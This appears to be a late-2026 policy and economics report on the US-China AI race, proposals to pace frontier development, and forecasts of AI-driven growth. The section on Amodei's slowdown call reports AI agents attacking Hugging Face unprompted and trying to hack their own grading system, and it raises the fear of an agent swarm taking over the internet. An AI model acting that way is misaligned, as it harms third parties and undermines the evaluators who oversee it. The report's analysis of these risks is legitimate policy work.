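Earlier examples of copying and overtaking make it doubtful that being first brings a lasting advantage. The argument also depends on the lead being in something that matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Amodei fears AI-driven drones, but building them also takes minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, which a better model doesn't supply by itself. Bauschard would count a lead as strategic if, for example, it let one side attack the other's weapons through cyberspace and the other couldn't detect the attack or recover from it.

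*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that a country permanently gives up the rules for a lead of only a few months. He also thinks deregulation makes a country less secure even while it is ahead. Without rules against misuse, the country's own AI companies may give adversaries better tools for propaganda in the near term and for biological weapons later.

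A lead of a few months might still be decisive if AI is improving itself quickly, but such a lead would also give China a reason to act first. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

### Would slowing down cost the lead?

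Parrack (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed answer in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He considers slowing only research, for example by capping the computing power that companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. He argues that the United States could do this and keep its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much AI computing power. He thinks a few months' lead in research matters less.

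More computing power speeds up research by letting companies run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By these estimates, the American company could give up about 70% of its research computing power and still keep pace.

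If American companies really worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should grow by almost 11 months every year. But DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after the OpenAI model it resembled, and nearly two years later the gap is still only three to six months, depending on the measure. Chinese developers may use their chips so efficiently that Parrack's estimate is too high. They may also be saving a lot of work by copying American models, in which case an American slowdown would slow them down too. Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader, but the follower has to do its own research to get ahead.

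Parrack considers the serious objection that China could pool its computing power in one project while the United States didn't. The United States has nine times as much computing power as China, but several companies share it. An American company with a quarter of it would have only 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project, and one with a ninth would have no advantage. The argument also depends on export controls, because without them China could narrow the gap by buying chips.

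Parrack argues that even if America lost its research lead, it could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces. If China put half of its computing power into research and America matched that amount, he calculates that America would have 17 times as much left for everything else as China. That figure assumes a single American project. If three American companies each matched China's whole research effort, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

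Racing can also waste time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, according to Parrack. A company that loses two months a year to such setbacks makes no more progress than one that works steadily at five sixths of the speed. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, which matters because China could quickly erase a lead by stealing them.

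Abiri similarly thinks regulation often helps innovation by making the rules clear. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental standards, which generally had little effect on companies' competitiveness. That is reasonable evidence that safety audits needn't slow a company down much, but it is weak evidence about limits on the speed of AI development, which are meant to slow companies down.

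### How much would racing have to achieve?

The hardest step in the argument to judge is the comparison between a Chinese victory and a catastrophe. A break-even calculation shows what someone has to believe to accept that step.

Let a safe American victory be worth 100 and a catastrophe 0, with R for the value of a safe Chinese victory. Let p be America's chance of winning at the slower speed, assuming no catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is c at the slower speed and c + d if America races. Racing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than

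d / (1 − c − d) × (p + R / (100 − R))

Suppose that at the slower speed America has a 60% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Racing can then raise America's chance of winning by at most 40 percentage points. The table gives the smallest increase that would justify the extra risk.

| Extra risk of catastrophe from racing | Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe (R = 0) | Chinese victory half as good as an American one (R = 50) | Chinese victory 80% as good (R = 80) |
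|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.7 points | 1.8 points | 5.2 points |
| 10 points | 7.5 points | 20 points | Never justified |
| 30 points | 30 points | Never justified | Never justified |

If racing adds only one percentage point of risk, almost any real gain in the chance of winning justifies it. If it adds ten, someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be half as good as an American one should favor racing only if it raises the chance of an American victory from 60% to 80%. Trump and his critics could therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, how dangerous China is, or both.

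The case for racing also depends on America's starting position. If America would win 90% of the time at the slower speed, ten extra points of risk are never worth it, even if a Chinese victory is as bad as a catastrophe. Going slowly is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, while racing to certain victory is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. If America would win only 20% of the time, raising its chance of winning by 2.5 points would justify the same risk. So officials who say that America is comfortably ahead weaken the case for racing. The argument is stronger for a country that is behind, and Chinese officials could use it just as well.

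Amodei adds that Chinese projects would take risks with AI that American companies are trying to prevent, which makes a Chinese victory less attractive. If its value is 50 but it carries an additional 20% chance of catastrophe, it is worth only 40, and the gain required to justify ten points of extra risk falls from 20 points to about 16. This helps the case for racing, but it assumes that American companies will still be more careful than Chinese projects once they speed up.

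Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers of racing, and each affects a different part of this calculation. The first is that China might win anyway, since America's chance of winning may hardly rise if an American sprint leads China to sprint too.

The second danger is war. A race would encourage armies to automate their decisions, possibly including those about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. Hidden cyberattacks would make this worse, because a government might enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its weapons. These are reasons to doubt that speed brings stability. Racing could shorten the period of uncertainty, but it would also leave less time to develop procedures like those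 the superpowers built over decades to manage nuclear risk.

The third danger is losing control of AI. Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but assuming that it will obey whichever government owns it when he writes about China. The two fears are compatible, since either outcome is possible, but who wins matters less as a loss of control becomes more likely.

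### Amodei's call to slow down

The argument got its most public test in September 2026, when the heads of several leading American AI companies said they wanted to slow down.

Their employees had asked first, in a July letter calling on the US government to help develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the frontier of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures from people at AI companies that month and close to 1,400 by mid-September. Amodei had argued in June for a regulator like the one for aviation, with mandatory outside tests and the power to block dangerous models. His proposal, set out in detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, dealt more with which models companies could release than with how fast they could develop them.

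In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed over the summer. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, without anyone asking them to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

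He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
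- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with checks on whether each side complies.

As Bauschard explains, Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". So he accepted most of the argument against slowing down, but he concluded that America could use its lead to work on safety as long as it didn't fall behind.

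By two measures, America's lead over China is well short of the year or two for which Amodei would like to slow down. On the index that Raschka used, the best Chinese downloadable model was 93 days behind in early December. On another, from Epoch AI, it was about six months behind, according to a comment on Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. Anthropic has argued that America could get a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing off remote access to chips and cracking down on distillation, as The Decoder reports. Without a Chinese agreement, Amodei needs China to fall further behind before America can slow down for as long as he would like, which is why a plan to slow down also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

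### Support, ridicule and a Chinese refusal

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the risks as overblown.

Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump responded on 13 September by accepting the need for some regulation but blaming the warnings on "negative forces". He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called Huang, who was speaking at a conference, and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax". He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

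Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that the government was less relaxed in June, when it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity protections. It used export control law because there was no law on AI safety. So the administration was willing to stop particular models that worried it, but objected to slowing the industry as a whole.

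David Sacks had a different objection. He told the company leaders that they set the pace themselves, could slow down whenever they liked, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of "regulatory capture", meaning that they wanted rules to protect them from newer rivals. He also said their motives weren't purely altruistic, because they faced huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

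Sacks was right that nobody was forcing any company to go fast, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted companies to act together. That could be illegal under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so he asked Washington for an exemption. Leicht and Singer mention concerns that the president could use the same law to stop companies from coordinating. They also note that some frontier developers hadn't joined the call, and that a single large developer that refused could leave the world facing almost as much risk.

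Other critics agreed that AI needed restraint but didn't want Amodei in charge of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and thought the industry shouldn't regulate itself. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed giving the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. Leavy (2026), by contrast, thought Trump's instincts were right in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

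Chinese officials and commentators criticized the plan rather than welcoming it as an advantage for China. The foreign ministry called the warnings fearmongering. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in the long run while trying to hold it back with chip restrictions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

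China's answer is good evidence that it will reject a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls, but it doesn't prove that China will never slow down. Amodei had offered China nothing in return for accepting a permanent disadvantage, and he couldn't speak for the US government. Nobody has yet tested how China would respond to a proposal that limited both countries equally.

### The summit and the White House accord

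Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month. The two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a later essay. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an AI failure for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

On 29 September Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the meeting, and reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

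The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more positive, because the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In effect, it gives companies support for the first part of his plan but not the second. That still has some value, because no company can trust its rivals to slow down until somebody can check what they are doing. Auditors with enough access could later check whether companies are obeying a limit on speed.

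The events do not fit a simple version of the race story. The president cited China as the reason not to slow down, while the companies in the race asked him to help them slow down. Their request does not mean they had rejected the argument, since Amodei's plan depends on staying ahead of China.

### What would a speed limit measure?

Before anyone can enforce a pace, they have to define it. Leicht and Singer list several possibilities, including limits on what models can do, on computing power, and on how companies divide their resources between current products and new systems. The proposals made so far differ a good deal:

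| Proposal | What it would slow | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | When developers may build AI above a given capability | The US government at first |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators inside the companies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing directly | Companies, their boards and outside auditors |
| Parrack, October 2026 | For example, computing power spent on research | Not specified |

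In November Amodei published five principles for a US law. Three cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is controlling the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his proposal, states could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and at the end of the month it delayed training its next model.

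In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. But he criticises Amodei for expecting careful engineering and moderate caution to be enough. He thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and that the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by competing at the frontier.

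On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was the reporting threshold in the executive order that Trump revoked in 2025. A rule based on that threshold would have missed them. A limit on the size of training runs could therefore leave companies free to make rapid progress through better methods.

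Kaplan still described computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so Parrack's suggestion to cap everything a company spends on research, rather than on one training run, could work. Measuring capabilities directly would be closer to what people worry about, but tests go out of date quickly, and a company might not discover what a model can do until after training it.

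By then members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That could delay releases without stopping companies from building and using better models internally.

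Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. In September 2026 Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months.

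## What executives, investors and economists forecast

How much a country loses by slowing AI development depends partly on how much growth AI would bring. Published forecasts of that growth differ several hundredfold, though some of the difference arises because forecasters use different units.

Forecasts are easiest to compare by how many percentage points AI adds to growth each year. Subtracting the growth expected without AI, about 2% a year in the United States, converts a forecast of total growth to this measure. Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years comes to about 0.7 points a year.

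### Executives and their companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay mostly about AI's dangers, Dario Amodei suggested that AI might make economic growth of 10–20% a year possible. In an interview summarised by Summify, he said he doesn't expect even faster growth because, although computing power for AI roughly triples every year, the economy can grow only as fast as people can build that computing power and put it to use.

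Anthropic published more specific scenarios in September. US GDP reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030 in the extreme scenario, where AI improves and spreads rapidly, and $34.1 trillion in the modest one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). Economic growth could reach 15% by 2030, according to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026).

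Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, presented the extreme figure to finance officials in Bangkok in October. He admitted that it sounded "very outlandish" but said it followed from the technology continuing to improve. Journalists then reported three different GDP increases for the same scenario. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) says output could nearly double. *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives a rise of almost 50%. *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the smallest increase.

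A rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47%, so "nearly double" is wrong. The 32% figure implies a starting point of $33.6 trillion, which is more than current American GDP, so the baseline is probably 2030 GDP without an AI boom. If so, the extreme scenario adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth for four years, and the modest scenario adds about 0.3.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, thinks GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", where AI keeps making things cheaper (Fortune, 2026). Falling prices wouldn't reduce real GDP by themselves, because statisticians adjust for them. But if a chatbot writes a letter for a few cents that a lawyer used to write for $500, statisticians may treat the two letters as different products and record a loss of output, even though the customer is just as well off. Altman's prediction is therefore hard to test, because he could be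 right about AI's benefits whether GDP rises or falls.

The highest figures come from people who work on AI or invest in it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner, who has since started an AI investment fund, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* interprets this as growth of 100% a year. Douglas's remark is also consistent with slower growth, since an economy that doubles twice in ten years grows by about 15% a year.

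### Banks and public bodies

Goldman Sachs's 2023 study also estimated that AI could raise growth in American labour productivity (output per hour of work) by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The ten years would start only after AI was in widespread use, so the bank could still expect ordinary growth until then. The Forecasting Research Institute collected nine official and private forecasts of average US economic growth for 2025–2029. Eight, including those from Goldman Sachs, the Federal Reserve and the IMF, were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%.

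*IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the IMF estimated in January 2026 that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth that year and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year over the medium term. In April the IMF still treated strong productivity gains as a possible upside rather than part of its main forecast. Its October forecast is for the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and for the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both years, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026). That forecast assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate.

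In *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), World Bank economists expect world productivity to grow by about 0.8% a year in the 2020s and 2030s without a boost from AI. Their first two scenarios add 0.6 percentage points to that rate, the midpoint of published estimates, and 1 point, a more optimistic figure. In a third, "transformative" scenario, productivity grows by 2.7% a year, which would match the fastest ten-year growth on record in any economy. The 2030s would then be the strongest decade for the world economy since the 1970s. The World Bank calls these scenarios illustrative upper bounds because they assume that poor countries gain as much as rich ones, despite having far fewer data centres and internet users.

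The OECD's estimates of how much AI could raise labour productivity growth in rich countries depend mainly on how quickly businesses adopt it. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), the OECD puts the gain at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did. For the American economy, 1.3% is about $416 billion in the first year. A 1.3-point gain is about twice the G7 countries' average labour productivity growth of 0.6% a year in 2014–2023.

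*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects forecasts from economists and institutions. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu is at the low end, expecting AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity. A model by Epoch AI is at the high end, with the world economy growing by 30% a year by 2035, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't expect such growth in America within ten years.

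### The forecasts on one scale

| Forecaster | Date | Period | Place | Points added per year | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Coming decade | Not specified | 28 or more | Superintelligence |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | By 2035 | World | About 27 | The model's standard settings |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Within 20 years | Not specified | About 16 | AI can do all work |
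| Amodei | January 2026 | No date | Not specified | 8 to 18 | Powerful AI |
| Anthropic, extreme | September 2026 | To 2030 | US | About 7 | Rapid progress and adoption |
| World Bank, transformative | June 2026 | 2026–2039 | World | 1.9 | Record productivity growth |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Ten years | US | 1.5 | Widespread adoption |
| Economists in the survey below | February 2026 | 2025–2029 | US | 1.3 | Rapid AI progress |
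| OECD | June 2025 | Ten years | US and UK | 0.4 to 1.3 | Depends on adoption |
| World Bank, other scenarios | June 2026 | 2026–2039 | World | 0.6 or 1.0 | Depends on productivity gains |
| IMF | January 2026 | Medium term | World | 0.1 to 0.8 | Depends on adoption |
| Economists in the survey below | February 2026 | 2025–2029 | US | 0.5 | None |
| Anthropic, modest | September 2026 | To 2030 | US | About 0.3 | Modest progress |
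| European Central Bank | March 2025 | Ten years | Euro area | 0.3 | None |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | To 2035 | US | 0.15 | None |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | Ten years | US | 0.07 | None |

(The first four rows are total growth minus 2%, or 3% for the world. The World Bank, European Central Bank and Acemoglu figures are for TFP, and those of Goldman Sachs and the OECD are for labour productivity.)

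Every figure above 2 points depends on AI far more capable than today's, while the unconditional forecasts are all at or below half a point. Acemoglu's estimate and Amodei's could both be right if today's kind of AI does little for growth and a much more powerful kind does a great deal, though Amodei would also have to be right that the powerful kind is coming soon.

The institutions in the lower half of the table agree more than independent forecasters would, because some of them reuse earlier work. The European Central Bank estimate and an IMF estimate of 0.2 points a year for Europe both use Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, modelled the effects of AI raising productivity growth by 1.5 points a year, but it took that number from earlier work, including Goldman Sachs's. Any important omission in Acemoglu's method would therefore affect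 several official forecasts.

### A survey of five groups

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the best evidence of what informed people expect when they all answer the same questions. Its final sample had 69 academic economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or research AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours each, on average.

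Participants forecast growth unconditionally, then under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, but the scenarios didn't include how many businesses would use it.

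On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Yet the median overall forecast of US growth was almost the same in every group:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
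| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

(The institute combined the two AI groups.)

The experts' growth forecast of 2.5% is slightly optimistic compared with the usual government and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. In the rapid scenario, the experts' forecasts rise to around 4%, which is strong by recent American standards but about as fast as the United States grew between 1951 and 1973.

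Economists mostly explained their caution by pointing out how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress might itself reduce growth if it caused unrest or led many people to leave the workforce. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these problems.

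The forecasts behind the medians are very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave growth in 2045–2049 an 80% chance of falling between 1% and 7%. AI experts put the range at 2.3% to 9.3%. Even 9.3% is below the bottom of Amodei's range.

The survey has several weaknesses. Only 147 (about 3%) of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted, excluding superforecasters, finished it. The institute reweighted the economists' answers by experience and location so that the sample resembled the larger group it had invited, but reweighting can't correct for every difference between people who accept an eight-hour survey and people who don't. The prizes rewarded good explanations rather than accurate forecasts, since nobody will know the outcomes for years.

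The institute's participants forecast less growth than some people in the AI industry do, and the institute suggests anchoring as one possible reason. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, and the survey displayed historical growth prominently next to the questions. Someone who sees decades of growth at 2–4% may feel that 5% is a bold forecast, even for a world in which machines outperform people at most tasks. Running the survey without the historical charts would show how much they influenced the results.

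The answers may also be out of date, because the survey closed in February 2026. A related panel that month thought rapid progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same. In October, the institute reported that about 80% of each group it asked expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

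### What the forecasters disagree about

Tom Cunningham, who collected the published forecasts, concluded that people disagree about "the AI, not about the economics". On this view, Acemoglu and Amodei would predict similar growth if they expected AI to have the same capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found instead that individual forecasters in its study disagreed mainly about the economics, although the five groups they belonged to gave similar answers.

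To separate the two kinds of disagreement, the institute estimated a full range of growth rates for each economist, with a probability for each rate. It then divided the variation in all their forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts:

- 78.7% was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- 16.1% was disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario.
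- 4.9% was each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% was disagreement between economists about which scenario would happen.

Only the second and fourth parts measure disagreement among the economists. The second is about 50 times as large as the fourth, so they disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the variation arose because each economist was very unsure about growth.

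A rough calculation shows why views about AI progress mattered so little. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. If growth is one percentage point higher in that scenario, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

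If people expected rapid AI to bring growth of 15%, the same change in probability would add about 1.7 points to their overall forecast. The pace of AI changes the forecast of the survey's economists little because they expect even very capable AI to have a limited effect, whereas Amodei expects powerful AI to make an enormous difference.

Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also reflect different assumptions about AI. The rapid scenario sets a minimum level of capability but no maximum, so economists may have imagined anything from AI that barely meets the description to AI that goes far beyond it. Some may have expected faster progress in software than in robots. The institute thinks this had a limited effect, because most participants who departed from the scenarios described the same pattern of quick progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

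### What the economy shows in late 2026

AI has already raised growth through spending on data centres and equipment. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (February 2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2025 and forecasts a similar contribution in 2026. That is close to the half point a year the survey's economists expect from AI, but it isn't evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

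Much of the spending also raises output in other countries. If a company spends $100 billion on an American data centre and $60 billion of that goes on imported chips, the project directly adds only $40 billion to American GDP. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF raised its forecasts most noticeably for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. AI investment has helped to offset the damage from a war in the Middle East that has kept oil above $100 a barrel, so a flat world growth rate doesn't mean that AI has had no effect.

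Productivity is a better test of the larger forecasts, and it hasn't clearly accelerated. In the survey's baseline figures for 2025, American labour productivity grows 1.94% a year and total factor productivity about 1%, both ordinary rates. Studies of individual tasks find much larger gains. In one that the World Bank cites, customer-support agents in the Philippines became 15% more productive with an AI assistant. In other cases, expert workers gained little or even became slower.

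Evidence from the job market is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Danish researchers found a similar decline, but it wasn't related to whether a company had adopted AI, so something else may have caused at least part of it.

Business adoption of AI is growing but far from universal. The World Bank estimated that less than a fifth of American firms used AI in June, and Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put the share at a quarter by December. The effect on profits has grown more slowly. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had hardly changed. That share counts companies with even a tiny gain, so it doesn't measure how large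 the gains are.

These data show that double-digit growth hasn't started. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will, because nearly all the high forecasts depend on AI that companies haven't yet built or widely adopted. Acemoglu would expect low measured gains in 2026, and so would an optimist who thinks the large gains will take longer.

Anthropic's extreme scenario is easier to test because it has a deadline. If US GDP is $32 trillion in 2026 and grows by 2.3% in 2027, as the IMF expects, it would have to grow by almost 11% a year for the next three years to reach the scenario's $44.4 trillion, in today's dollars, by 2030. If growth is still near 2% at the end of 2028, the scenario will be practically impossible.

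### Do the optimists gain from being believed?

The people who forecast the most growth generally also have the most to gain if others believe them. When Clark spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was preparing to go public. 财联社 reported that the company's expected value had fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. An investor who expected 15% growth would pay more for the shares than one who expected 2.5%. Aschenbrenner's fund and Musk's companies would also benefit if investors expected high growth.

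The IMF and the World Bank also have incentives, even though they have no shares to sell. An official forecaster who wrongly predicts 15% growth would look foolish, while many others would share the error of predicting 2%. This could make official forecasts too cautious, just as selling shares could make a company's forecasts too bold. Academic economists also have reputations to protect, especially if they have taken a well-known position on AI.

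A conflict of interest makes a forecast less informative but doesn't make it false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI will bring double-digit growth, and that an AI executive would be 90% likely to predict such growth if it were coming and 80% likely if it weren't. Hearing the prediction should then raise your estimate only to about 11%. The prediction is no reason to lower your estimate below 10%, however much money the executive stands to make.

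The belief may also come before the financial interest, since someone who expects AI to transform the economy has a good reason to join an AI company or buy its shares. Holding those shares may therefore be evidence of sincerity. Kahn reports that Anthropic's staff have pledged to donate some of their shares, which weakens the accusation that they only want to get rich. They could still want a high share price so that they have more to give away.

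Executives also predict bad outcomes. Anthropic's 15% growth scenario included mass unemployment, and Clark called for strict international rules on AI in his Bangkok speech. These statements could hurt the company by frightening customers or inviting regulation. They could also help it, because a product that might transform the world sounds more valuable than ordinary software.

About half of the survey's AI experts worked in the industry, yet the group's median forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5%, the same as the economists'. This is weak evidence that working in AI isn't enough to produce very high forecasts. For 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, however, AI experts expected 5.3% and economists 3.5%. The AI experts' higher forecast could reflect self-interest, better knowledge of the technology or less knowledge of economics. The sample included only 27 people from the industry, too few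 to distinguish between these explanations.

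## Why the growth forecasts differ

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth run from under 0.1 percentage points to more than 10. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can do cheaply, how much the remaining work limits growth, whether AI also speeds up research and adds to the workforce, and how long the changes take. Self-interest can't explain all of the gap, since economists with no financial stake in AI companies disagree too.

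### How much work AI can do cheaply

Many of the low forecasts use the same formula. Suppose a company spends a tenth of its budget on translation and AI makes translation 30% cheaper. The company's total costs then fall by 3%. Hulten's theorem applies this arithmetic to a whole economy:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, breaks this into four numbers. AI could help with about 20% of work, measured by its share of GDP. Using it would be profitable in 23% of those cases. Where companies do use it, labour costs fall by 27%, and labour accounts for 57% of the value of the tasks. So the gain is

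0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context, lowers his estimate to 0.53%.

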